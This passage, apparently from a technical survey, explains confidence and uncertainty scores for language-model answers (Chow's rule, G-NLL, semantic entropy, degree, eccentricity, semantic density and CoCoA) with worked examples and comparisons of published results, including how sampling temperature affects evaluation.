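Aichberger and colleagues' second argument for G-NLL is that finding an answer with near-maximum probability takes fewer samples than estimating entropy. Suppose the answers whose log-probability is close enough to the maximum have a total probability of 0.3. Their bound implies that ten ordinary samples are enough to find one of these answers with 95% confidence. Their bound for entropy depends on the whole range of log-probabilities. If these span 20 nats, estimating entropy to within 0.5 nats with the same confidence takes about 2,950 samples. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the entropy bound covers the worst case and real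 distributions may require far fewer samples.

When the greedy answers were the ones labelled, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 in the experiments, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best sampling method. The theory predicts that G-NLL will do better, but the gap is small and has more than one possible cause. G-NLL matches the task loss, and it also avoids the noise of estimating a distribution from ten samples.

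### When some errors are worse than others

Chow's rule uses only the probability of the most likely answer because it assumes the same penalty for every wrong answer. If the penalty depends on how wrong an answer is, the probabilities of the other answers also matter.

In the bridge example, if the loss is squared error, answering y has an expected loss of σ² + (y − μ)². For the first bridge, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, answering with the mean of 500 has an expected loss of 400. For the second, with a standard deviation of 2, answering 510 has an expected loss of 4 + 100 = 104. A system that always answers with the mean should therefore rank questions by variance, which measures only spread. Unlike the z-score, we can also use expected loss to compare answers to different questions.

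*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) applies the same idea to text. It converts each sampled answer into a simpler object, such as a class, a list or a graph, and chooses a way to measure the distance between these objects. The best answer is the one with the smallest average distance to the samples, and that distance is its uncertainty. If the distance is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, the best answer is the most common class and the uncertainty is one minus its share of the samples, as in Chow's rule.

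Lists give a different result. Tomov and colleagues ask which oceans border the USA and imagine three samples, "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". If the distance between two lists is the number of items that appear in only one of them, the best list contains only items that appear in at least half of the samples. No ocean does, so the best list is empty. Its average distance from the samples is 1, compared with 1.33 for the list "Pacific".

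These scores were tested on four instruction-tuned models with 20 samples per question. The matched score had the best average rank on four of the five kinds of task. On the fifth, TriviaQA, where answers are either right or wrong, the matched score is one minus the top share, which was competitive with existing methods but not the best. It is optimal for that target only if the model's probabilities are correct, which was not guaranteed in the experiment.

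### If the probabilities are not calibrated

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer frequencies can be used as probabilities of being right. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and recorded the share in the largest group. They call a model calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time among questions where that share is 70%. This kind of calibration is close to what Chow's rule requires when the most likely answer is the one labelled right or wrong.

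Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly. They suggest this is because training should make easy improvements, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. For example, if a model gave its leading answers a probability of 70% but they were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its training loss.

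Models were often no longer well calibrated after further training or when they reasoned step by step. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Most deployed models have had further training and many reason before answering, so the assumption behind the A and B example is weakest for the models people use.

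If a model is overconfident in the same way on every question, so that a higher top share still means a higher chance of being right, ranking answers by top share is still best, and only the threshold needs to change. For example, if answers with a top share of 0.9 are right 70% of the time, a system that requires 70% accuracy from its least certain answers should set the threshold at 0.9.

The ranking fails when the error in the probabilities differs between kinds of question. Answers to mathematics questions with a top share of 0.6 might be right 95% of the time, while answers to trivia questions with a top share of 0.8 are right 60% of the time. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, gave an example of the same problem in ordinary classification, where the estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low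 for another, so no single threshold rejects the right cases. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. On optical and radar images of farmland, this gave a nearest-neighbour classifier higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate they tried. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, which favours their method, with five thresholds, over Chow's rule, with one.

Entropy can also help when a model is calibrated only on average. Suppose the top share is 0.55 on a group of questions, and the leading answer is right 65% of the time when it has one strong rival and 45% of the time when it has many weak ones. If the two cases are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense, but a score that also used entropy would rank these questions better than the top share alone. Chow's claim that the rest of the distribution is irrelevant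 holds only if the probabilities are right for each distribution, not just for each value of the top share.

When the target is whether a randomly sampled answer is correct, the sum of squared probabilities is the best score only if every answer's probability is accurate, including those of unlikely answers. Otherwise, it is best to rank questions by expected accuracy. For example, if a model gives the correct answer to a GSM8K problem with probability 0.6 and four wrong answers with probability 0.1 each, its expected accuracy is 0.6 but the sum of squares is 0.40.

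If only one meaning is correct, a model's expected accuracy is the share of its samples with that meaning, which cannot exceed the share of the most common meaning. This limit holds whether or not the model is calibrated. If the most common meaning has a share of 0.2, at least 80% of the model's answers are wrong. A share of 1 does not show whether the answers are right, because the model may always give the same wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit for other distances.

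### If paraphrases divide the probability

Chow's rule applies to classes, which for a question are the meanings of the answers, but a language model assigns probabilities to wordings. In the Australian example, the string "Canberra" has probability 0.324, while answers that name Canberra make up 0.6 of the samples. The estimated error rate is therefore 0.68 if it is based on the string's probability, but 0.4 if it is based on the share of samples.

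Ranking questions by the probability of their most likely string can be misleading, because some answers can be phrased in more ways than others. The ranking would be unaffected if every answer's probability were divided in the same proportion. Suppose one question has a leading answer with probability 0.8, divided equally among four wordings, and another has two possible answers with probability 0.5 each, both with only one wording. The first question is safer, because its leading answer has a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.5. But its most likely string has a probability of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the second question, so string probability ranks the second as safer.

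*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) describes "ChowSum", a rule that uses an answer's negative log-probability to decide when a model should hand a task to an expert. For a greedy answer, this negative log-probability is the same as G-NLL. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) points out that summing over tokens can give short, poor answers a better score than long, good ones, and that dividing the sum by length can over-correct and send too many short answers to the expert. Both the sum and the average can also hide a single very uncertain token among many predictable ones.

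Both conclusions from A and B still hold if group probabilities replace string probabilities. The top group's share is the right score for the most common meaning, and the sum of squared shares is the right score for a random sample. Aichberger and colleagues derive the first score from the zero-one score and call it maximum cluster probability. It requires several samples, so it takes more compute than G-NLL, and they leave open whether it can be approximated with less.

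Their results are consistent with paraphrasing being a weakness of G-NLL. G-NLL beat all the sampling methods in 10 of 12 comparisons with short answers, but in only 3 of 6 with full sentences, which can be worded in many more ways.

### If the greedy answer is not the most likely one

In the earlier example where greedy decoding missed the most likely sequence, G-NLL was a poor approximation to −ln p(y*|x), at 1.61 instead of 1.16.

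This does no harm if the system returns the greedy answer. Chow's argument concerns the answer the system gives, and if each string is right with the probability the model assigns it, the greedy answer is right 20% of the time. G-NLL uses that probability. The supposedly more accurate score, 1.16, describes y*, which this system's user never sees. It is the right score for a system that searches for y* and returns it.

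Grouping answers by meaning creates a similar gap. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" probability 0.3 in a single wording and Canberra 0.6, split equally among four wordings. Greedy decoding may return "Sydney". Maximum cluster probability, the top group's share, is then 0.6, which is too high because the returned answer is right only 30% of the time.

In Aichberger and colleagues' simulations, greedy decoding found the most likely sequence in all but one of the settings, but the sequences had only two to four tokens. Real answers are longer and come from far larger vocabularies. Tomov and colleagues' results on TriviaQA suggest that, for short factual answers, it matters little whether a system returns the greedy answer or the most common class among 20 samples. The error rates of the two methods differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for each of the four models tested. Similar error rates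 do not show that the methods gave the same answers, and where they differ, the score should apply to the answer the system returns.

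## How to compute confidence in a particular answer

Most confidence scores compare the scored answer with other answers from the same model. We can calculate the main scores by hand from the ten answers about the capital of Australia. Six are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne.

### Counting repetitions

The simplest score is the share of reference samples that match the scored answer. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this sampling repetition. They generate a greedy answer, draw ten more at temperature 0.5, and count how many of the ten match the greedy answer, ignoring case and punctuation.

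With exact matching, "Canberra" scores 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.2, because exact matching treats "It's Canberra" and "Canberra" as different answers. Matching by meaning gives the earlier values of 0.6 and 0.3. Cole and colleagues briefly tried a classifier that judges whether two answers are equivalent, but it didn't meaningfully improve the results, probably because their prompts led the model to give short answers.

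Counting how often an answer appears among samples has two advantages over reading off p(y|x). First, the count reflects settings such as temperature, which change how often the model gives each answer. Second, a model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer by many chains of reasoning. The answer's probability is the sum over all of these chains, which nobody can compute, but the share of samples that give the answer estimates it.

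Cole and colleagues compared repetition with sampling diversity, a question-level score equal to one minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. Despite the name, a high value means that the answers vary little. The Australian samples have six wordings, so the score is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 for every answer to the question. Counting the three meanings instead would give 0.7.

They tested both scores on PaLM, a Google language model, using clear questions and ambiguous ones such as "Where does the new fallout game take place?" For the ambiguous question sets, they prompted the model to write a more specific question, such as one about the game Fallout 76, and then answer it. An answer counted as right if it fitted any interpretation that annotators had listed. The table gives the AUROC for both scores and for a third method, the probability of the answer.

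| Questions | Probability of the answer | Diversity, U(x) | Repetition, C(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, clear ones only | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.829 | 0.844 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.821 |
| SituatedQA, time missing | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.797 |
| SituatedQA, place missing | 0.759 | 0.743 | 0.800 |

Repetition worked better than diversity on all five sets, with the largest gaps on ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a system could answer 26.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy if it ranked them by repetition, but only 16.1% if it ranked them by diversity. Repetition with three samples had an AUROC of 0.769, about the same as diversity with ten.

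This is weaker evidence for answer-specific scores than it looks. Diversity records only how many different answers occur, so it is 0.8 for both a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split. Repetition may have done better partly because it makes finer distinctions, and Cole and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, which can also distinguish the two splits. Each question had only one labelled answer, so the test could not measure how well a score separates good and bad answers to the same question. In the one exception to the pattern, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM had an AUROC on clear questions of 0.807 with diversity and 0.797 with repetition.

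"Repetition" is also used as the name of a question-level score. *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024) presents the method as Cole and colleagues' but measures how often the most common answer appears among the sampled answers, rather than how often the greedy answer does.

The share of ten samples that give a particular answer is a rough estimate of the model's probability of giving it. If the model's true probability of naming Canberra is 0.6, the share in a new set of ten samples will be between 0.4 and 0.8 about 90% of the time. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling short answers also produces many duplicates. It replaces sampling with beam search, which extends several probable answers in parallel and returns distinct ones.

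The score also depends on whether the answer being scored is one of the samples. In the example, "Melbourne" scores 0.1 only because it matches itself. A separate greedy answer that matched none of the ten samples would score 0.

### Degree and eccentricity

Matching by meaning still requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair of answers. Lin and colleagues use graded similarities instead. For every pair of the m sampled answers, they compute a similarity a(yᵢ, yⱼ) between 0 and 1. Because the result can depend on the order, they average the two directions to get wᵢⱼ. The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all the samples, including itself. In this notation, the matched pair of scores described earlier is

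C_Deg(x, yⱼ) = (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

U_Deg(x) = 1 − (1/m) Σⱼ C_Deg(x, yⱼ)

If two answers have similarity 1 when they name the same city and 0 otherwise, the confidences are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the uncertainty is 0.54.

Graded similarities help with the earlier television service example, where semantic entropy put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse. If the classifier scores the two directions 1 and 0, the similarity is 0.5. With five samples of each wording, grouping would give either answer a confidence of 0.5, while the degree gives (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 0.75.

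Lin and colleagues report that the choice of similarity measure matters more than how it is used afterwards. Of their measures, Jaccard similarity takes the least compute. It divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "It's Sydney" and "It's Canberra" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share one out of four, or 0.25, although they mean the same thing.

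The other two similarity measures use the entailment classifier. One is the probability that the first answer entails the second, and the other is 1 minus the probability that they contradict each other. Lin and colleagues asked a model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and its answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". The answers were mostly poor but did not contradict one another, so the contradiction-based measure made the model look certain. The entailment-based measure correctly showed high uncertainty, and it performed best overall.

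Eccentricity uses the same similarities to place the answers in a space, and then measures how far each lies from the centre. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the similarities in a matrix W and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
3. Take the eigenvectors of L that belong to its k smallest eigenvalues. The jth entries of these vectors are the coordinates vⱼ of answer j.
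4. Subtract the average position v̄ from each vⱼ.

The confidence in an answer is its distance from the centre with a minus sign, and the uncertainty about the question combines all the distances:

C_Ecc(x, yⱼ) = −‖vⱼ − v̄‖

U_Ecc(x) = √(Σⱼ ‖vⱼ − v̄‖²)

In the Australian example, similarities of 0 and 1 produce three separate groups, so it makes sense to keep three coordinates. Every Canberra answer lies at (1/√6, 0, 0), every Sydney answer at (0, 1/√3, 0) and the Melbourne answer at (0, 0, 1). The distance of an answer from the centre simplifies to √(1/n − 1/m), where n is the size of its group. This gives a confidence of −0.26 for Canberra, −0.48 for Sydney and −0.95 for Melbourne.

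The question-level uncertainty is √2, or 1.41. When groups are this clearly separated, it equals the square root of one less than the number of groups, so it contains no more information than a count of meanings. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both have an uncertainty of 1, but their confidences differ. In the nine-to-one split, confidence is −0.11 for the answer given nine times and −0.95 for the one given once. In the even split, it is −0.32 for either answer.

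Eccentricity values can be used as probabilities only after they are calibrated on questions with known answers. Lin and colleagues found this calibration simple.

### Semantic density

If the model's token probabilities are available, drawing the same answer three times is wasteful, because its probability is known after the first draw. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore use each distinct answer once and weight it by its probability. Their score adapts kernel density estimation, a standard method for estimating how densely data points lie around a given location. For a scored answer y and M distinct reference answers, the semantic density is

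SD(x, y) = Σᵢ p(yᵢ|x) K(y, yᵢ) / Σᵢ p(yᵢ|x).

The kernel K measures how close two answers are in meaning. Qiu and Miikkulainen imagine a space in which the distance between two answers is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 (the square root of one half) if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are contradictory. The kernel is one minus the squared distance, so it is 1 for equivalent answers, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. This is the Epanechnikov kernel, a common choice in statistics, without its usual constant. The constant depends on the number of dimensions, so keeping it would make densities from different spaces impossible to compare.

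Nobody has to construct the space. An entailment classifier reads the two answers, each with the question in front of it, and gives the probabilities that they are equivalent (pₑ), unrelated (pₙ) or contradictory (p_c). The expected squared distance is p_c + ½pₙ. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, the kernel reduces to

K = 1 − p_c − ½pₙ = pₑ + ½pₙ.

Suppose the classifier is certain that answers naming the same city are equivalent and that answers naming different cities contradict each other. The six wordings in the Australian example have a total probability of 0.821, including 0.541 for the Canberra wordings and 0.226 for the Sydney wordings. The densities are 0.541/0.821 = 0.66 for "Canberra" and 0.226/0.821 = 0.28 for "Sydney".

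In the full procedure, Qiu and Miikkulainen find the reference answers with diverse beam search, which favours answers unlike those it has already found. They also normalise for length by replacing each answer's probability with its Lth root, where L is the number of tokens in the answer. The Australian answers have two, four or five tokens, including the end marker, and taking the root changes the densities to 0.61 for Canberra and 0.31 for Sydney.

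Taking the root also shrinks the gap between probable and improbable answers. Two five-token answers with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 get weights of 0.87 and 0.40, so a ratio of 50 to 1 becomes about 2 to 1. As answers get longer, the density gets closer to an unweighted average over distinct wordings, and an improbable answer counts almost as much as a probable one. An answer that can be phrased in many ways then gets a higher density because more of its phrasings are among the references.

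Giving unrelated answers a value of 0.5 can also make the density misleading. If a model gave ten unrelated answers with equal weights, as in the plague example, each would score 1 against itself and 0.5 against each of the other nine, for a density of 0.55. That is about twice the density of "Sydney", which a third of the model's answers support. Qiu and Miikkulainen recommend a fixed threshold for detecting unreliable answers, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept all ten.

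As written, semantic density requires token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. For those models, Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest weighting each answer by its frequency, which requires more samples. Semantic density then becomes a degree confidence with pₑ + ½pₙ as the similarity, and its values for the Australian answers are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### CoCoA

Semantic density uses probabilities to weight the reference answers. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, use the probability of the scored answer itself and combine it with agreement. Their starting point is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from machine translation that selects the answer with the lowest average loss when compared with the model's other possible answers. As in Tomov and colleagues' method, that loss also serves as the answer's uncertainty, and different losses lead to different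 scores:

- If the loss is 1 when two answers differ in wording and 0 when they are identical, the average is 1 − p(y|x).
- If the loss is one minus the similarity s(y, y′), the average is the mean dissimilarity between the answer and the samples.
- If the loss is u(y|x) × (1 − s(y, y′)), where u measures the model's uncertainty about the scored answer, the average is a product of the two, because u does not depend on the sample y′ and can be moved outside the average.

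The third loss gives CoCoA, whose name stands for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches:

CoCoA(x, y) = u(y|x) × (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − s(y, yᵢ)).

For the uncertainty score u, Vashurin and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the answer, that value divided by the number of tokens in the answer, or the mean entropy of the next-token distributions along the answer. A high u indicates low confidence in the answer.

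The derivation shows how the formula fits into decision theory but does not give a reason to choose this loss. In Chow's rule, the task sets the penalty for a wrong answer, whereas here the penalty for saying "Canberra" when the answer is Sydney depends on how probable the model finds the wording "Canberra". The case for multiplying the two factors therefore rests on experiments.

If u is −ln p(y|x) and each similarity is either 0 or 1, CoCoA gives "Canberra" a score of 1.13 × 0.4 = 0.45 and "Sydney" a score of 1.82 × 0.7 = 1.27. "It's Canberra" scores 1.79 × 0.4 = 0.72, which is worse than "Canberra" although both mean the same. CoCoA therefore keeps some of the sensitivity to phrasing that semantic methods were designed to remove. Using the log-probability per token instead would reverse the order of the two Canberra answers, as in the first section.

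Vashurin and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the answer's own dissimilarity with the average over all pairs of samples. They argue that this loses the focus on the answer being evaluated. A user who sees "Sydney" needs to know how well that answer agrees with the others, and the agreement between two "Canberra" samples doesn't show this. In the Australian example, the average over all pairs is 0.54, so the altered score is 0.61 for "Canberra" and 0.98 for "Sydney". The ratio between them falls from 2.8 to 1.6.

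The experiment tested the three choices of u on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven datasets of questions, translations and summaries. When the scored answer was the greedy one, the original formula had the higher PRR in 55 of the 63 comparisons. The average gain was only 0.016, and the largest was 0.046, on CoQA with Mistral. Six of the eight losses were on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and those six were at most 0.004. Vashurin and colleagues did not report error bars, but the gains are too consistent across models and datasets to look like noise.

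The gap is probably so small for two reasons. First, the experiment removes only one of the score's two answer-specific parts, since the altered score still contains u(y|x). Second, greedy answers usually belong to the largest group, where an answer's own dissimilarity and the average over all pairs tend to rise and fall together. The gap can be much larger for other answers. When the scored answer was the most probable of several samples and u was its negative log-probability, switching from the average to the answer's own dissimilarity raised Mistral's PRR on French–English translation from 0.543 to 0.712.

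Dropping u gives a more direct comparison between a question-level score and an answer-specific one. For greedy answers, the answer's own mean dissimilarity had a higher PRR than U_Deg on question answering and translation for all three models. On translation with Llama, for example, its PRR was 0.421, compared with 0.302 for U_Deg. U_Deg did better on summaries for two of the three models. Vashurin and colleagues describe using an entailment classifier for U_Deg and a different similarity model for their own score, so part of the difference in PRR may come from the similarity measure.

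Adding the two factors generally worked less well than multiplying them, probably in part because they differ in scale. The mean dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, but the negative log-probability of a long answer can be far larger and dominate the sum.

The similarity model in CoCoA reads two texts together and returns a similarity score from 0 to 1. It worked best on average, but a measure that compares texts piece by piece did better on summaries. Vashurin and colleagues warn that general similarity measures can miss small errors in tasks that require precise reasoning. For example, two worked solutions to a mathematics problem may be almost identical except for the final number, which determines whether they are right.

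Drawing the samples is the most computationally demanding part of CoCoA, so a version called CoCoA Light predicts the mean dissimilarity instead. A small network is trained to make this prediction from the language model's internal activations for its greedy answers. Training requires sampled answers to a set of questions, but no labels for which answers are right. After training, the system generates only the answer it returns. On question answering with Llama, using CoCoA Light reduced the PRR only from 0.451 to 0.449.

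### Claims in a long text

These scores are harder to apply to a whole biography or report, which may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong. Sampling the text again doesn't help much, because a second biography may mention different facts and so neither confirm nor contradict the first. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to score each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the text into individual factual claims.
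2. For each claim, a language model writes several questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question several times, with the user's request and the text written before the claim in its prompt.
4. The answers to each question, together with the original claim, are grouped by meaning, and the entropy of the groups is computed.
5. The average entropy over the questions is the uncertainty of the claim.

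Suppose a text says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the question "When did the bridge open?" gets three new answers: 1932, 1932 and 1934. Counting the original claim, three of the four answers are 1932, so the entropy is 0.56. If a second question asks what happened to the bridge in 1932 and every answer is that it opened, the entropy is 0. The claim's uncertainty is the average of the two, 0.28.

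Using several questions makes the result depend less on the wording of any one. The method can also locate an error within a text, which a single score for the whole text cannot do. But because it uses entropy, it measures how much the answers disagree without regard to which side the claim is on. If all three new answers to the first question had been 1934, the groups would again have had sizes three and one, and the entropy would still have been 0.56, even though none of the new answers would have supported the claim, instead of two out of three.

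More samples make this problem worse. If ten new answers all say 1934, the entropy with the original claim included is only 0.30, so stronger evidence against the claim makes it look safer. The share of new answers that agree with the claim would be 0 in both cases. Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest splitting long answers into claims and computing the semantic density of each. This would avoid the problem because density depends on agreement with the claim itself.

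### When the model repeats a mistake

All the sampling-based scores assume that agreement between a model's answers can stand in for confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call this the consistency hypothesis in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. The assumption fails when a model repeats a mistake, which is why semantic entropy misses such errors. The last column of the table shows what the answer-specific scores would be if all ten samples were the single word "Sydney".

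| Score | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | "Sydney", if all ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, exact wording | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Degree confidence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Eccentricity confidence | −0.26 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Semantic density, without the root | 0.66 | 0.28 | 1 |
| CoCoA (lower is better) | 0.45 | 1.27 | 0 |

Every value in the last column is the best possible, although the answer is wrong. The probability term in CoCoA doesn't help, because a mean dissimilarity of 0 makes the product 0 whatever the probability is. Claim-specific semantic entropy would also be 0 if the model repeated the mistake in answer to every question. Scoring a particular answer instead of the question therefore doesn't help detect an error that the model makes consistently.

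Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss factual errors a model learned from its training text. They also note that sampling at temperature 0 makes the scores useless, because every sample is then the same. Agreement is informative only if the model had a real chance of answering differently. P(True) does not depend on agreement between samples, but a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may well give the answer "Sydney" a high score.

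Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing the model with a few others of similar size. The method measures how similar the model's answers are to one another and to the other models' answers, then adds the difference between these two similarities to the usual uncertainty. Suppose one model says "Sydney" ten times out of ten, while another says "Canberra" eight times and "Sydney" twice. The first model's answers have a similarity of 1 to one another but an average of only 0.2 to the second model's. The difference of 0.8 reflects a disagreement that samples from the first model alone could not show. The comparison fails when the other models make the same mistake, which is a real possibility for common misconceptions because models learn from much of the same text.

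## Which answer is scored, and at what temperature

An uncertainty score and the label it should predict often come from different settings of the same model. A typical test draws the reference samples at a fairly high temperature but produces the scored answer greedily or at a low temperature. The samples and the scored answer then follow different distributions, so a score can describe the samples well but predict the answer's label poorly.

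### How temperature changes the probabilities

For each possible next token v, a language model computes a number z_v, called a logit. The probability of the token at temperature τ is

p_τ(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/τ, and then rescaling so that they sum to 1, gives the same result. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so they become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling. At 0.1 the power is 10, and almost nothing remains of the second and third.

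| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

If each token is a complete answer, a test that samples at temperature 1 and scores an answer drawn at temperature 0.1 combines the first and last rows. About half the samples differ from the first answer, but the scored answer is almost always the first.

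Temperature rescales the probabilities of the possible next tokens without changing their ranking, so the greedy answer is the same at every temperature. In longer answers, it does this token by token, so sampling at a temperature near 0 gives the greedy answer even when another whole answer is more probable.

Which of two questions is safer can also depend on the temperature of the scored answer. In the earlier comparison, question A had two answers with probability 0.5 each, and question B had one with 0.55 and nine with 0.05 each. The next table again assumes that each answer is right with the probability the model gives it at temperature 1.

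| Temperature | A: chance that a sample is right | B: chance that a sample is right | A: entropy | B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.69 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.515 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

B's answer is more likely to be right than A's at temperatures below about 0.55, and B's entropy is lower than A's below about 0.59. Entropy therefore ranks these two questions correctly at nearly every temperature, as long as the samples and the scored answer are drawn at the same one. If the samples are drawn at temperature 1 and the scored answer at 0.1, the ranking is wrong, because A has the lower entropy but B's answer is more often right. Drawing the samples at 0.5 would correct the ranking.

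Lowering the temperature much further would not help. At 0.1, the entropy would be 0 both for question B and for a question whose leading answer has a probability of 0.95, although one answer is far safer than the other.

### Settings in published tests

Kuhn and colleagues generated the scored answer with a form of beam search that keeps five partial answers and extends them with some randomness. Their reference samples came from ordinary sampling, usually at a temperature of 0.5. Later papers sometimes simplify this. For example, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) describes the scored answer as greedy. It also reports that Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so the two best-known papers on semantic entropy used different temperatures to compute it.

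Two further studies show how common the split is. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, test detectors in five languages and label an answer generated at temperature 0. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Quantification in Natural Language Generation*, study questions that take several steps of reasoning and start from a greedy answer. (This is a different group from the Lin and colleagues who wrote *Generating with Confidence*.)

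| Work | Scored answer | Reference samples |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Beam search with sampling, five beams | Usually 10, at 0.5 |
| Cole and colleagues | Greedy | 10, at 0.5 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Greedy | 10, at the best settings for each sampling method |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Greedy, or the most probable sample | Temperature 1, from the 50 most probable tokens |
| Lin, Feng and colleagues | Greedy, or an answer from the largest group | 5, with the model's default cut-offs for improbable tokens |
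| Datta and colleagues | Temperature 0 | "High temperature" |
| Lamb and colleagues | Greedy, or answers from the most confident group | 10, at 0.5, 1 or a tuned temperature |

An AUROC for "semantic entropy" from one row is therefore not directly comparable with one from another row, even on the same questions, because both the samples and the answers being scored differ.

### Greedy answers and random samples

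Many systems return greedy or low-temperature answers, especially where users need the same output each time, which is one reason to score them. Such answers also tend to be more accurate. Vashurin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the scored answer before deciding which to use in their main experiments. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracies for MMLU and GSM8K and automatic quality scores for the rest.

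| Dataset | Greedy | Random sample | Most probable sample | Most probable per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.686 | 0.625 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| CoQA | 0.499 | 0.359 | 0.529 | 0.462 |
| MMLU | 0.590 | 0.430 | 0.597 | 0.587 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.432 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.848 | 0.608 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| French–English translation | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.852 | 0.859 |

The gap is largest on GSM8K, where the greedy answer was right more than twice as often as a randomly sampled one. Randomness probably reduces accuracy more there than in two-word answers, because a worked solution has many tokens and one wrong number can make the final answer wrong.

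Vashurin and colleagues used the greedy answer and the most probable sample in their main tests, on the grounds that these give the best output. That holds for most of the datasets, but on GSM8K the most probable sample was hardly better than a random one, and with Falcon 3 7B it was worse (0.205 against 0.313). Dividing the log-probability by length before choosing the sample raised the first figure to 0.593, so the raw probability may have favoured short solutions that left out steps.

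One reason to score a random sample is that it comes from the distribution that the uncertainty score measures, so its chance of being right is the expected accuracy at the sampling temperature. On GSM8K, Llama's sampled answers are right 23% of the time and its greedy answers 55% of the time, so labeling the greedy answer tests a score based on the samples against much more accurate answers. A sampled answer is also closer to actual use if the system samples its replies.

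If the scored answer is sampled, its label depends on a random draw. A greedy answer's label is repeatable, but it doesn't measure how often the other answers are right. Labelling several samples per question reduces the noise.

### When the best method changes

The choice of scored answer can also change which method wins. Vashurin and colleagues ran their main comparison once with the most probable sample as the scored answer and once with the greedy answer. One of the methods was SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), which averages over the samples but gives more weight to the words and samples that matter most for the meaning. These are the average PRRs for Llama on question answering:

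| Score | Most probable sample | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.381 |
| SAR | 0.479 | 0.414 |
| Average dissimilarity (U_Deg) | 0.422 | 0.406 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.356 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.395 | 0.409 |
| CoCoA, with perplexity | 0.571 | 0.454 |

Perplexity beats SAR in the first column and loses to it in the second. The same reversal occurred with Mistral and Falcon, and on translation as well as question answering, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. On summaries, perplexity was ahead in both settings for all three models. So in six of the nine comparisons, which method did better depended on which kind of answer was scored.

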